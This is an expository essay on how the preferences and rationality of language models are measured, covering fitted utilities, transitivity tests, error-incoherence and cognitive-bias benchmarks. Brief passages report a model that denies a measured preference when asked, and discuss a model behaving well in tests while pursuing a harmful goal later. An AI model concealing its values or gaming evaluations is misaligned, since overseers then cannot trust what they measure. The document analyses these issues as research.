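There is a simple limit on what such mixtures can produce. Consider the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Any strict ranking of the suppliers makes at least one of them true and at most two, since all three together would form a cycle. The average over any mixture of rankings must therefore also lie between one and two:

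$$1 \ \le\ P(A \succ B)+P(B \succ C)+P(C \succ A)\ \le\ 2$$

The three equally common rankings give a sum of exactly 2. If the agent made each of the three choices 70% of the time, the sum would be 2.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain its choices. Its preferences would have to form a cycle at least a tenth of the time.

| Agent | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Majority choices | Could rankings explain it? |
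|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule with weights 6, 3, 1 | 67% | 75% | 14% | 1.56 | A, then B, then C | Yes |
| Three equally common rankings | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.00 | Cycle | Yes |
| 70% on each pair | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.10 | Cycle | No |
| Orderly majorities | 90% | 90% | 40% | 2.20 | A, then B, then C | No |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | None | Yes |

An engineer who looked only at majority choices would call the agent with three rankings inconsistent, though it need not be. The engineer would also mistake the agent with orderly majorities for a consistent one, even though it chooses C over A too often for any mixture to fit.

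In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used mixtures of rankings to reassess the evidence that people have intransitive preferences. They reconsidered Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They pointed out that violating weak stochastic transitivity does not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive, and found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from one choice to the next.

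The mixture test is easy to pass, as the coin tosser shows. If the three percentages were picked at random between 0 and 100, an agent would pass two times in three. With more than five options, an agent can also stay within the limit for every set of three even though no mixture fits all its choices.

The test also needs a lot of data. With 250 runs of each pair, the gap between a sum of 2.1 and the limit of 2 is about twice its standard error. With ten runs, the standard error is about 0.25, much larger than the gap. The test also assumes that the agent uses the same mixture of rankings for every pair. If naming C in a question made the agent more likely to use the second ranking (B, C, A), the sum could exceed 2 even though each ranking is consistent.

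### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a language model two of these at a time and told it to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and in both orders. They chose later pairs from events that had similar fitted utilities or had been compared only a few times.

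Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models' choices fitted a single set of utilities better. They also drew sets of three events and found that the chance of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Answering each of the three questions by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. An agent that followed Luce's rule with weights of 6, 3 and 1 would produce one 14% of the time, and an agent that answered each question from a new ranking, drawn from the three equally common ones, would produce one 33% of the time. A rate below 1% is therefore strong evidence that the answers have some order. A high rate would be weaker evidence of inconsistency, because noise alone can produce it.

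The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, some of them disturbing. They estimate how many units of one thing a model would trade for another by fitting a curve to its utilities for different quantities. By this method, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when someone asks directly.

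Later researchers have used the same method on other questions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education, with ten answers to each. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 sets of fitted utilities, each of which predicted more than 85% of the choices left out of the fitting. This supports the finding that a ranking predicts most choices. But the usual accuracy score depends only on which option a model chooses more often, so a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority.

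*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether the utilities affect anything else the models do. The researchers gave a model the same task twice and changed only what success would lead to. In one version it was an event the model had ranked highly, and in the other an event it had ranked low. Judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. The researchers describe the result as a gap between utility and behaviour. A model can give orderly answers about what it prefers without working harder to get it, which weakens the case for treating the utilities as goals.

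### Wording, order and context

Averaging over both orders prevents a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference for a particular event, but it also hides the habit. Suppose the purchasing agent compares two suppliers and always picks whichever comes first. Each supplier wins half the time on average, so a fitted model will treat the agent as indifferent. An agent that tosses a coin gets the same average. The engineer can distinguish the two by looking at each order separately. The coin tosser will pick a given supplier about 50% of the time in either order, while the other agent will always pick it when it comes first and never when it comes second.

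Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they measured depended on how they asked the question. They translated it into seven languages, reworded it, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options, and put it after long, unrelated records of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these versions.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) thought these changes were too superficial, because models usually answer as part of a larger task. They asked five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

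In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" and which was more democratic. Trhlik and colleagues kept only the choices that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the countries, about 80% of the total. They compared each pair of tasks for each model and trait, and found statistically significant differences in 37% of 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama-3.1-8B the least, so greater capability did not make the rankings more stable.

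Their second experiment used 50 outcomes and the method from *Utility Engineering*. When the task changed, different kinds of outcome stayed in broadly the same order, but rankings within each kind varied considerably. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A claim that a model values one life as much as ten others may therefore hold only for the form of question that produced it.

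Sensitivity to context is sometimes justified. An agent that orders from C for a hospital and from B for a factory responds to a difference that matters. A school essay and a Reddit post have different readers, so a model may have reason to choose different examples for them. There is much less reason for life expectancy in Kenya to depend on the kind of text someone is writing, but 31% of comparisons on the two factual traits also differed significantly. These shifts are systematic, so sampling noise does not explain them. They also need not break transitivity, since a model may rank options consistently within each task.

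### One noisy ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking with noise could account for models' choices. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of items within each of four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with randomly chosen labels.

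Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with the departures that chance alone would produce under a single noisy ranking. In nearly every case, the departures were too large to be explained by chance. They then repeated the test using only answers to one wording in one order, and the result held for every model and task, so differences in wording and order don't explain all of the inconsistency.

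Their single-ranking model assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. The model in *Utility Engineering* gives each item its own standard deviation, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity too, as in the example of the little-known supplier. Chawla and colleagues' general result therefore does not rule it out. In one of their examples, however, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The *Utility Engineering* model, like any model with independent utilities and a single ranking, cannot produce such a cycle of majority choices except by chance in the sample.

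Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, as in Condorcet's paradox. They fitted mixtures of up to five noisy rankings and tested them on held-out pairs. In most cases the mixtures predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Chawla and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model as a parliament, since it learned from millions of writers with incompatible values.

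Treating a model's choices as a mixture of rankings suits moral dilemmas but not questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B used rankings that put Denver third among 50 American cities by population about 41% of the time, while its most common ranking put Denver 41st. Each of these rankings is transitive, but at most one could be right, and none is, because Denver is 19th. Fitting a mixture can show that a model's choices are less chaotic than they look, but anyone who wants facts from the model should still treat the variation as error.

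The evidence for mixtures is also incomplete. In three of the four tasks, the method found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, although the test had shown departures from a single ranking in those tasks too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. An engineer could look for this evidence by asking the purchasing agent about several pairs within one conversation. If the agent picks one ranking at the start and keeps it, its answers within each conversation should be transitive even when its answers across conversations are not.

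### Error-incoherence

The tests so far need no right answers. When a question does have a right answer, a researcher can check whether a model makes the same mistake each time or different ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to study how advanced AI might fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make consistent mistakes, while a "hot mess" should make mistakes that serve no goal.

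They divide a model's error into squared bias and variance, as in the delivery example, but they take the averages over repeated runs of one fixed model. Bias is then the error of its average answer, and variance is how much its answers change between runs. For a set of questions $q_i$, they define

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

The result is 0 if the model repeats the same mistakes on every run, and 1 if none of its error is consistent.

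In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included scientific questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), fixing software bugs (SWE-bench), and multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, collecting three answers with each set.

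Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually accompanies harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in most cases, so the results do not show that telling a model to think for longer makes it erratic. Models may instead write more on runs where their reasoning has gone off track.

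The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 showed no rise on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error came from inconsistency.

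Combining several answers to the same question reduced variance without changing bias. Averaging groups of o4-mini's answers to GPQA reduced the variance in proportion to the size of the group. But an agent that has already sent money to a supplier cannot average that payment with others.

### What the score measures

The measure has an odd property on a pass/fail test, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Hägele and colleagues use squared error for the individual software tests in SWE-bench. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, then

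$$\text{error}=1-p,\qquad \text{bias}^2=(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p)$$

Dividing the variance by the error leaves $p$. For a single test, the error-incoherence is simply the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

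A model that is right nine times in ten has an error of 0.10, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. A model that is right one time in ten has the same variance but an error of 0.90, so its error-incoherence is 0.1. Raising a model's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts its variance by almost two-thirds but increases its error-incoherence.

The score is more informative over many tests. Suppose two models each pass 90 of 100 tests on average. One always fails the same ten tests, and the other has a 10% chance of failing each test. The first model's error-incoherence is 0, and the second's is 0.9. Retrying would help the second model but not the first. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why scores rise with reasoning length. If all the tests in a group had the same pass rate, harder groups would have lower scores, but Hägele and colleagues found higher scores where models reasoned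 for longer and did worse.

A pass/fail score cannot show whether failures are alike. A programmer's assistant that fails a test in a new way on every run scores 0, just like one that always makes the same mistake. A score that records which wrong answer the model gave can separate them. If the right supplier for the purchasing agent is B and each supplier gets its own 0 or 1, the 60/30/10 split gives a total squared error of 1.40 and a variance of 0.54, so the error-incoherence is about 0.39. At a temperature of zero, the agent always orders from A and the error-incoherence falls to 0, but the agent is now wrong on every run.

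### Does a low score show a goal?

Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* object that its measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything makes no inconsistent errors, so it counts as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, accepts the point about the broken model. He says the measure covers only the share of error that is inconsistent, not how many errors there are or how consistent a model is when it succeeds. Hägele and colleagues revised their summary of the research to make this clearer, saying they care mainly about what errors look like rather than how often they occur.

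The critics also thought the paper overstated its results about model size, since errors became less incoherent or stayed equally incoherent as size increased in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that greater capability does not consistently make errors more coherent. The revised summary describes the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the evidence.

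A more serious dispute concerns much more powerful systems. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. The critics reply that a model that makes very few errors, nearly all of them random, could still be dangerous, because it might behave well in tests and pursue a harmful goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted result, so its errors would appear as bias. That is true once someone observes the harmful behaviour, but if the model behaves well throughout the test, the evaluator has no such errors to measure.

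He also argues that measured trends predict advanced systems better than thought experiments do. Trends in AI have often held across a wide range of model sizes, but here the trend with size differs between tasks, so there is little to extrapolate. The rise with reasoning length is much steadier, but it comes from tasks with known answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure bias where nobody can state the right answer.

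A low error-incoherence score does not establish that a system has a goal. Suppose the purchasing agent always orders from the top row, where A appears. Its score is 0, although it is not trying to achieve anything by choosing A. If the engineer shuffles the rows between runs, the agent orders from each supplier a third of the time, and its score rises to 0.5 even though the agent itself has not changed.

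A high error-incoherence score doesn't rule out a goal either. The agent that inspects 30% of B's deliveries at random does so to keep B honest at a lower cost than inspecting them all. An evaluator whose answer key required an inspection every time would mark 70% of the agent's decisions as errors and give it an error-incoherence of 0.3. If the answer key required no inspections, the score would be 0.7.

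## What tests of language models measure when they report irrationality

A researcher who calls a language model irrational has compared its answers with some standard and found that they differ. The model may have made a mistake, or the standard may not suit the question. Psychologists argued over these two explanations for people's answers to puzzles long before anyone gave the same puzzles to a language model.

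### Linda the bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known of these puzzles in 1983, and *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) reprints it. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second.

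The laws of probability rule this out, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

$$P(T \text{ and } F) \le P(T)$$

Suppose that 5 of every 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are feminists. Then the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%. Judging the second to be more likely is the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. As *Meaningless is better* (2024) explains, they thought people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a typical feminist more than a typical bank teller.

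Gigerenzer objects that this norm leaves out what the question conveys. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, and the description of Linda would be pointless if only logic mattered. Readers may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. On that reading, 1 woman in 100 fits the first option and 4 fit the second, so most people answer correctly. Far fewer people make the mistake when the question asks how many of 100 such women fit each option. But many people still ranked the conjunction higher when Tversky and Kahneman added the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", so misreading probably explains only some of the answers.

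The philosopher L. J. Cohen had made a more general objection in 1981. He argued that no experiment of this kind could show that people are irrational:

1. The only source for norms of reasoning is what ordinary people find correct when they think carefully.
2. A theory of people's underlying ability to reason has to account for the same judgements.
3. That ability therefore cannot conflict with the norms. A wrong answer must come from a slip, a lack of training, or an experimenter who applied the wrong norm.

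Cohen compared slips in reasoning to the grammatical mistakes of someone who knows the language well. Critics reply that some people still endorse bad inferences after careful thought, such as expecting heads because a coin has just landed tails five times.

His argument does not extend to language models, because nobody derives the norms of reasoning from a model's judgments. A model could therefore entirely lack the ability to reason correctly. But an experimenter can still apply the wrong norm to a model, and a single wrong answer may be an occasional error by a model that usually answers such questions correctly.

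### The first tests on language models

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave 12 classic puzzles to the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at a temperature of zero. It answered six correctly. It chose the feminist bank teller and gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat-and-ball problem.

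Binz and Schulz also called all 12 answers human-like. They used this label for any answer that was correct or a common human mistake, so it does not show that GPT-3 reasoned as people do. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only A and 7 could break the rule, but most people turn over A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, and this correct answer counted as human-like even though most people don't give it.

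When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. They also told it that 15% of a city's taxis were blue and 85% green, and asked for the probability that a taxi in an accident was black. It answered 20%. Both answers are wrong, and people don't typically make these mistakes.

A second set of tasks measured success by expected payoff, whereas the puzzles had measured whether GPT-3 gave the answer that logic or probability requires. In more than 13,000 problems, GPT-3 chose between two gambles and lost points according to how far the expected payoff of its choice fell below that of the better gamble. It did better than chance but worse than people.

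*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used the Cognitive Reflection Test and semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption that readers tend to miss. For example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say two, although the ark was Noah's. GPT-3 made errors much like people's, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them, behavior that Hagendorff and Fabi call "hyperrational". A company that wants reliable advice would prefer GPT-4, but a researcher who wants a model to stand in for human survey participants might prefer GPT-3 because its mistakes are closer to those people make.

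Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite both studies in their survey, along with their own 2024 experiments, in which they gave several models each task repeatedly. The models' answers often varied between runs, and many of their mistakes differed from the ones people usually make. Binz and Schulz could not have seen variation between runs because they set the temperature to zero.

### Better than people at shopping

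Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how consistent GPT-3.5's choices were. Andrews describes how they asked it to divide budgets in four areas: risk, spending over time, sharing with others, and food. They scored its choices on Afriat's measure of consistency, where a perfectly consistent buyer would get 1 and the earlier buyer of bolts and washers would get 0.8. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in every area, higher than people in comparable experiments.

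GPT-3 got half of the puzzles wrong and GPT-3.5 did extremely well on the budget test. These results are compatible because the puzzles have right answers, while the budget test checks only whether choices are consistent. Andrews notes that the test used only two goods per problem and a limited number of budgets, though it was powerful enough for Chen and colleagues' purposes.

The high score also may not carry over to other settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. The survey also raises the question of whether budget theory applies to language models at all. The theory assumes a single agent with explicit budgets, and to apply it, researchers have to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

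### Six kinds of norm in one benchmark

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined tests from six fields, each with its own standard for a rational answer. They tested 20 models released between 2022 and 2024, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, and ran some of the tests on later reasoning models.

| Field | Example | What earns a high score |
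|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Rating the statement "I frequently examine my feelings" | Agreeing |
| Cognitive science | A patch of lily pads doubles daily and fills a lake in 48 days. When did it fill half? | Answering 47 |
| Decision-making | John lives in a fancy neighbourhood and comes from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Which is he? | Answering that he is probably a nurse |
| Economics | A questionnaire about risky activities | Taking fewer risks and seeing more danger in them |
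| Game theory | Cooperating with or betraying another player in a single round | Betraying |
| Collective rationality | The same game, repeated indefinitely | Earning close to the highest possible payoff |

The question about John has a clear norm. Nurses outnumber doctors by 199 to 1, so "doctor" would be the better answer only if his description were more than 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses. The psychology questionnaires have a much weaker norm. A model gets a higher score for rationality if its answers describe it as often examining its feelings, whether or not it has any.

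In the single-round game, each player earns 40 points if both cooperate and 25 if both betray. Zhou and colleagues give betrayal the highest score because it earns a player more whatever the other does, even though both players would earn more if both cooperated. In the indefinitely repeated game, cooperation can be in each player's interest because the other can punish betrayal later. Zhou and colleagues score that game by what the players earn. A model that always cooperates can therefore score badly in the single-round game and well in the repeated one.

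The economics tests include an offer of a 50% chance of winning $80 and a 50% chance of losing $50. The offer is worth $15 on average, and refusing it counts as aversion to loss, which lowers a model's score. But the same field also gives higher scores to models that avoid risk. Whether it is rational to refuse depends on what the chooser already has. Suppose the utility of money is the logarithm of total wealth $W$, so that each extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Refusing is then right if

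$$(W+80)(W-50) < W^2$$

which holds for anyone with less than about $133. The question does not specify the chooser's wealth.

Overall, the benchmark scores models on how well they conform to these norms, not on how closely they resemble people. Zhou and colleagues use human scores only for comparison, so a model that copied every human mistake would get the same score as people. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, people averaged 0.21, while GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and three other models all scored 1.00, so the trick questions that GPT-3 failed do not distinguish these six models.

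Language models do better than people on some tests of rationality and worse on others. On abstract versions of the four-card puzzle, people scored 0.19, GPT-4o scored 0.33, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00. When the rule was about the legal drinking age, people scored 0.44 and all six models scored 1.00. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 on a test for the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, on which people averaged 0.59. Most models also scored below people in game theory.

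Averaging such results into a single figure for rationality hides what the model did. In cognitive science, o1 averaged 0.77 and people 0.58. For the purchasing agent, overestimating its influence over suppliers might matter more than getting any number of lily pad puzzles wrong.

### Mistake or taste?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a model's answers follow a norm of rationality from whether they resemble human answers. They label each answer as rational, as the mistake that most people make, or as neither. Their norms are expected utility for preferences and Bayes's rule for beliefs. They tested twelve models from four companies. The most advanced models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

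The larger and newer models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences were more like people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on people's ratings partly explains this, but they did not test it.

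Kahneman and Tversky devised one of the preference questions, which comes in two versions. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, you choose between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. This violates expected utility if only the final amount matters. Someone who dislikes losing money they already have could say the two versions differ, and a critic would then have to explain why that dislike should not count.

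*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter norm in part of its test. A model that turns down a gamble with a positive expected value because it might lose gets the maximum score for bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat caution about risk as a preference to be measured. In June 2026, they asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, both in per cent, and fitted the utility function

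$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

A higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. It was positive for every model, at about 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Suppose one investment returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities are about 6.0 and 4.7, so it should usually choose the safer one. For GPT-4o mini, they are about 6.8 and 7.8, so it should usually choose the riskier one. GPT-4o would count as biased on a test that requires choosing the highest expected return. By Buchanan and Foster's standard, the two models just have different tastes for risk, and a company should choose the one whose taste matches its own.

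Buchanan and Foster also checked the models' choices against six axioms. Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk, and almost all made highly transitive choices. But when both options were identical, nine of the twelve nearly always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster count this as a violation because one of the axioms requires identical options to be equally likely choices. Ordinary consistency doesn't require this. An indifferent buyer may take the first of two identical boxes every time, and Buchanan and Foster agree that the habit is harmless when the options are identical.

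The language models also did badly on another axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a clearly worse third option is added. Gemma 4 had the lowest average score, 0.122. One way to get such a score is to choose an option 99.9% of the time before the third is added and 98.5% afterwards. The odds fall from 999 to about 66, but a buyer would hardly notice the difference. Like the axiom about identical options, this one belongs to a particular random-utility model, so a low score may show only that the utility model doesn't fit the choices, not that the choices are bad.

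Buchanan and Foster chose models that could answer with a single token without reasoning first. They compare these answers to fast, intuitive human judgements, so the scores may not apply to a model that works through a problem before choosing.

### Puzzles the model has already read

Famous puzzles appear in textbooks and on websites, usually with the answer. A model trained on text about the Linda puzzle may reproduce the explanation without being able to apply it elsewhere. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal trial in which the researchers changed Linda's name to Marta and her age to 33. When they then asked ChatGPT about the original puzzle, it explained the puzzle with textbook accuracy. They wondered whether ChatGPT recognized the trick by reasoning or imitated people well enough to produce the expected answer.

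Training text can also lower a score, since it contains people's mistakes as well as the corrections. GPT-3 may have learned the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, 10 cents, this way. It still gave that answer when Binz and Schulz garbled the question so that the bat cost a dollar more than "the bat".

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the effect of familiar questions by changing names and numbers in three of their tests. GPT-4o scored 0.882 both before and after, while DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588. They conclude that familiarity made little difference. However, the scores are consistent with a set of only 17 questions, in which case DeepSeek-V2.5's fall would be a single answer. The changes were also so small that the check can detect memory of the exact wording but not of the trick. In the lily-pad question, for example, they replaced 48 days with 24, and a model that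 has learned to subtract one from the number given will still answer correctly.

*Meaningless is better* replaces the words likely to trigger a bias with meaningless strings. This improved models' reasoning, which suggests that some errors depend on associations with those words. The improvement doesn't show that a model would be unaffected by those associations in ordinary text.

The manufacturer could write its own puzzles instead of using the famous ones. It could ask the purchasing agent in one session how probable it is that B's next delivery will be late, and in another how probable it is that the delivery will be late and B's drivers will be on strike. If the second probability is consistently higher, the agent commits the conjunction fallacy in a case it is unlikely to have read about. Asking for the numbers in separate sessions also makes it harder to argue that one option changed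 how the agent interpreted the other.

### Answering in character

Zhou and colleagues begin many questions with "Please act like a participant in this survey", and in the games they tell the model to act as a human player. A model that followed these instructions well would give a typical person's answers, including the mistakes, so a low score could mean that it had imitated a person successfully.

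All six models answered every question on the Cognitive Reflection Test correctly, so they clearly were not imitating typical people. It is harder to tell whether they were doing so on questionnaires, because a model's answer that it avoids making decisions may describe its own behaviour or that of the participant it was asked to play.

When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, their answers became only modestly more rational. Adding useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases. According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Wen found that assigning models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their budget choices much less consistent. Assigning a role that sounds rational may therefore raise a model's score on one test of rationality and lower it on another.

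An evaluator can measure the effect of a role by asking the model the same questions with no role, as a typical participant, and as a careful expert. If the mistakes appear only when the model answers as a typical participant, they are evidence about the character it was playing. The manufacturer should test its agent with the instructions it will use in deployment, because those also give the agent a role.

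Even when a model isn't playing a role, a human-like mistake does not show a human-like cause. *CogBias* (2026) uses the term "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that resembles people's, and makes no claim about the process behind it. That definition is enough to score answers against a norm, but not to decide whether a model reasoned badly from its own beliefs.

### One result under six definitions

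Suppose the manufacturer removes A from the list and tests the purchasing agent on B and C alone. The quotes are the same on every run, and an order has an expected cost of €11,050 from B and €12,000 from C. The agent always orders from whichever supplier is listed first. A benchmark would probably record this as position bias. Whether it is irrational depends on the definition of rationality and on facts that the test did not record.

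| Definition | Verdict | Further fact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Irrational, unless the agent has no preference between B and C and uses the order to break the tie | Whether it takes the dearer of two otherwise identical quotes when that one comes first |
| Success by a stated measure | Irrational if the measure is expected total cost, since the agent pays €950 too much whenever C comes first | Which measure the manufacturer set before the test |
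| Satisficing | Rational if both quotes are good enough and the agent reads from the top | The agent's aspiration level, and whether it skips a first quote that falls short of it |
| Bounded optimality | Irrational if the same machine could run a program that compares the quotes for less than the saving, which averages €475 an order when B and C come first equally often | The cost of comparing, and whether the agent's weights count as part of the machine |
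| Ecological rationality | Rational if the lists it meets at work put the cheapest supplier overall first, and irrational if their order is random | How the marketplace sorts its quotes |
| Relation among beliefs, goals and reasons | Irrational if the agent wants the lowest cost and believes that B offers it even when it orders from C; arational if it has no beliefs or goals | What its other choices and answers show about its beliefs and goals |
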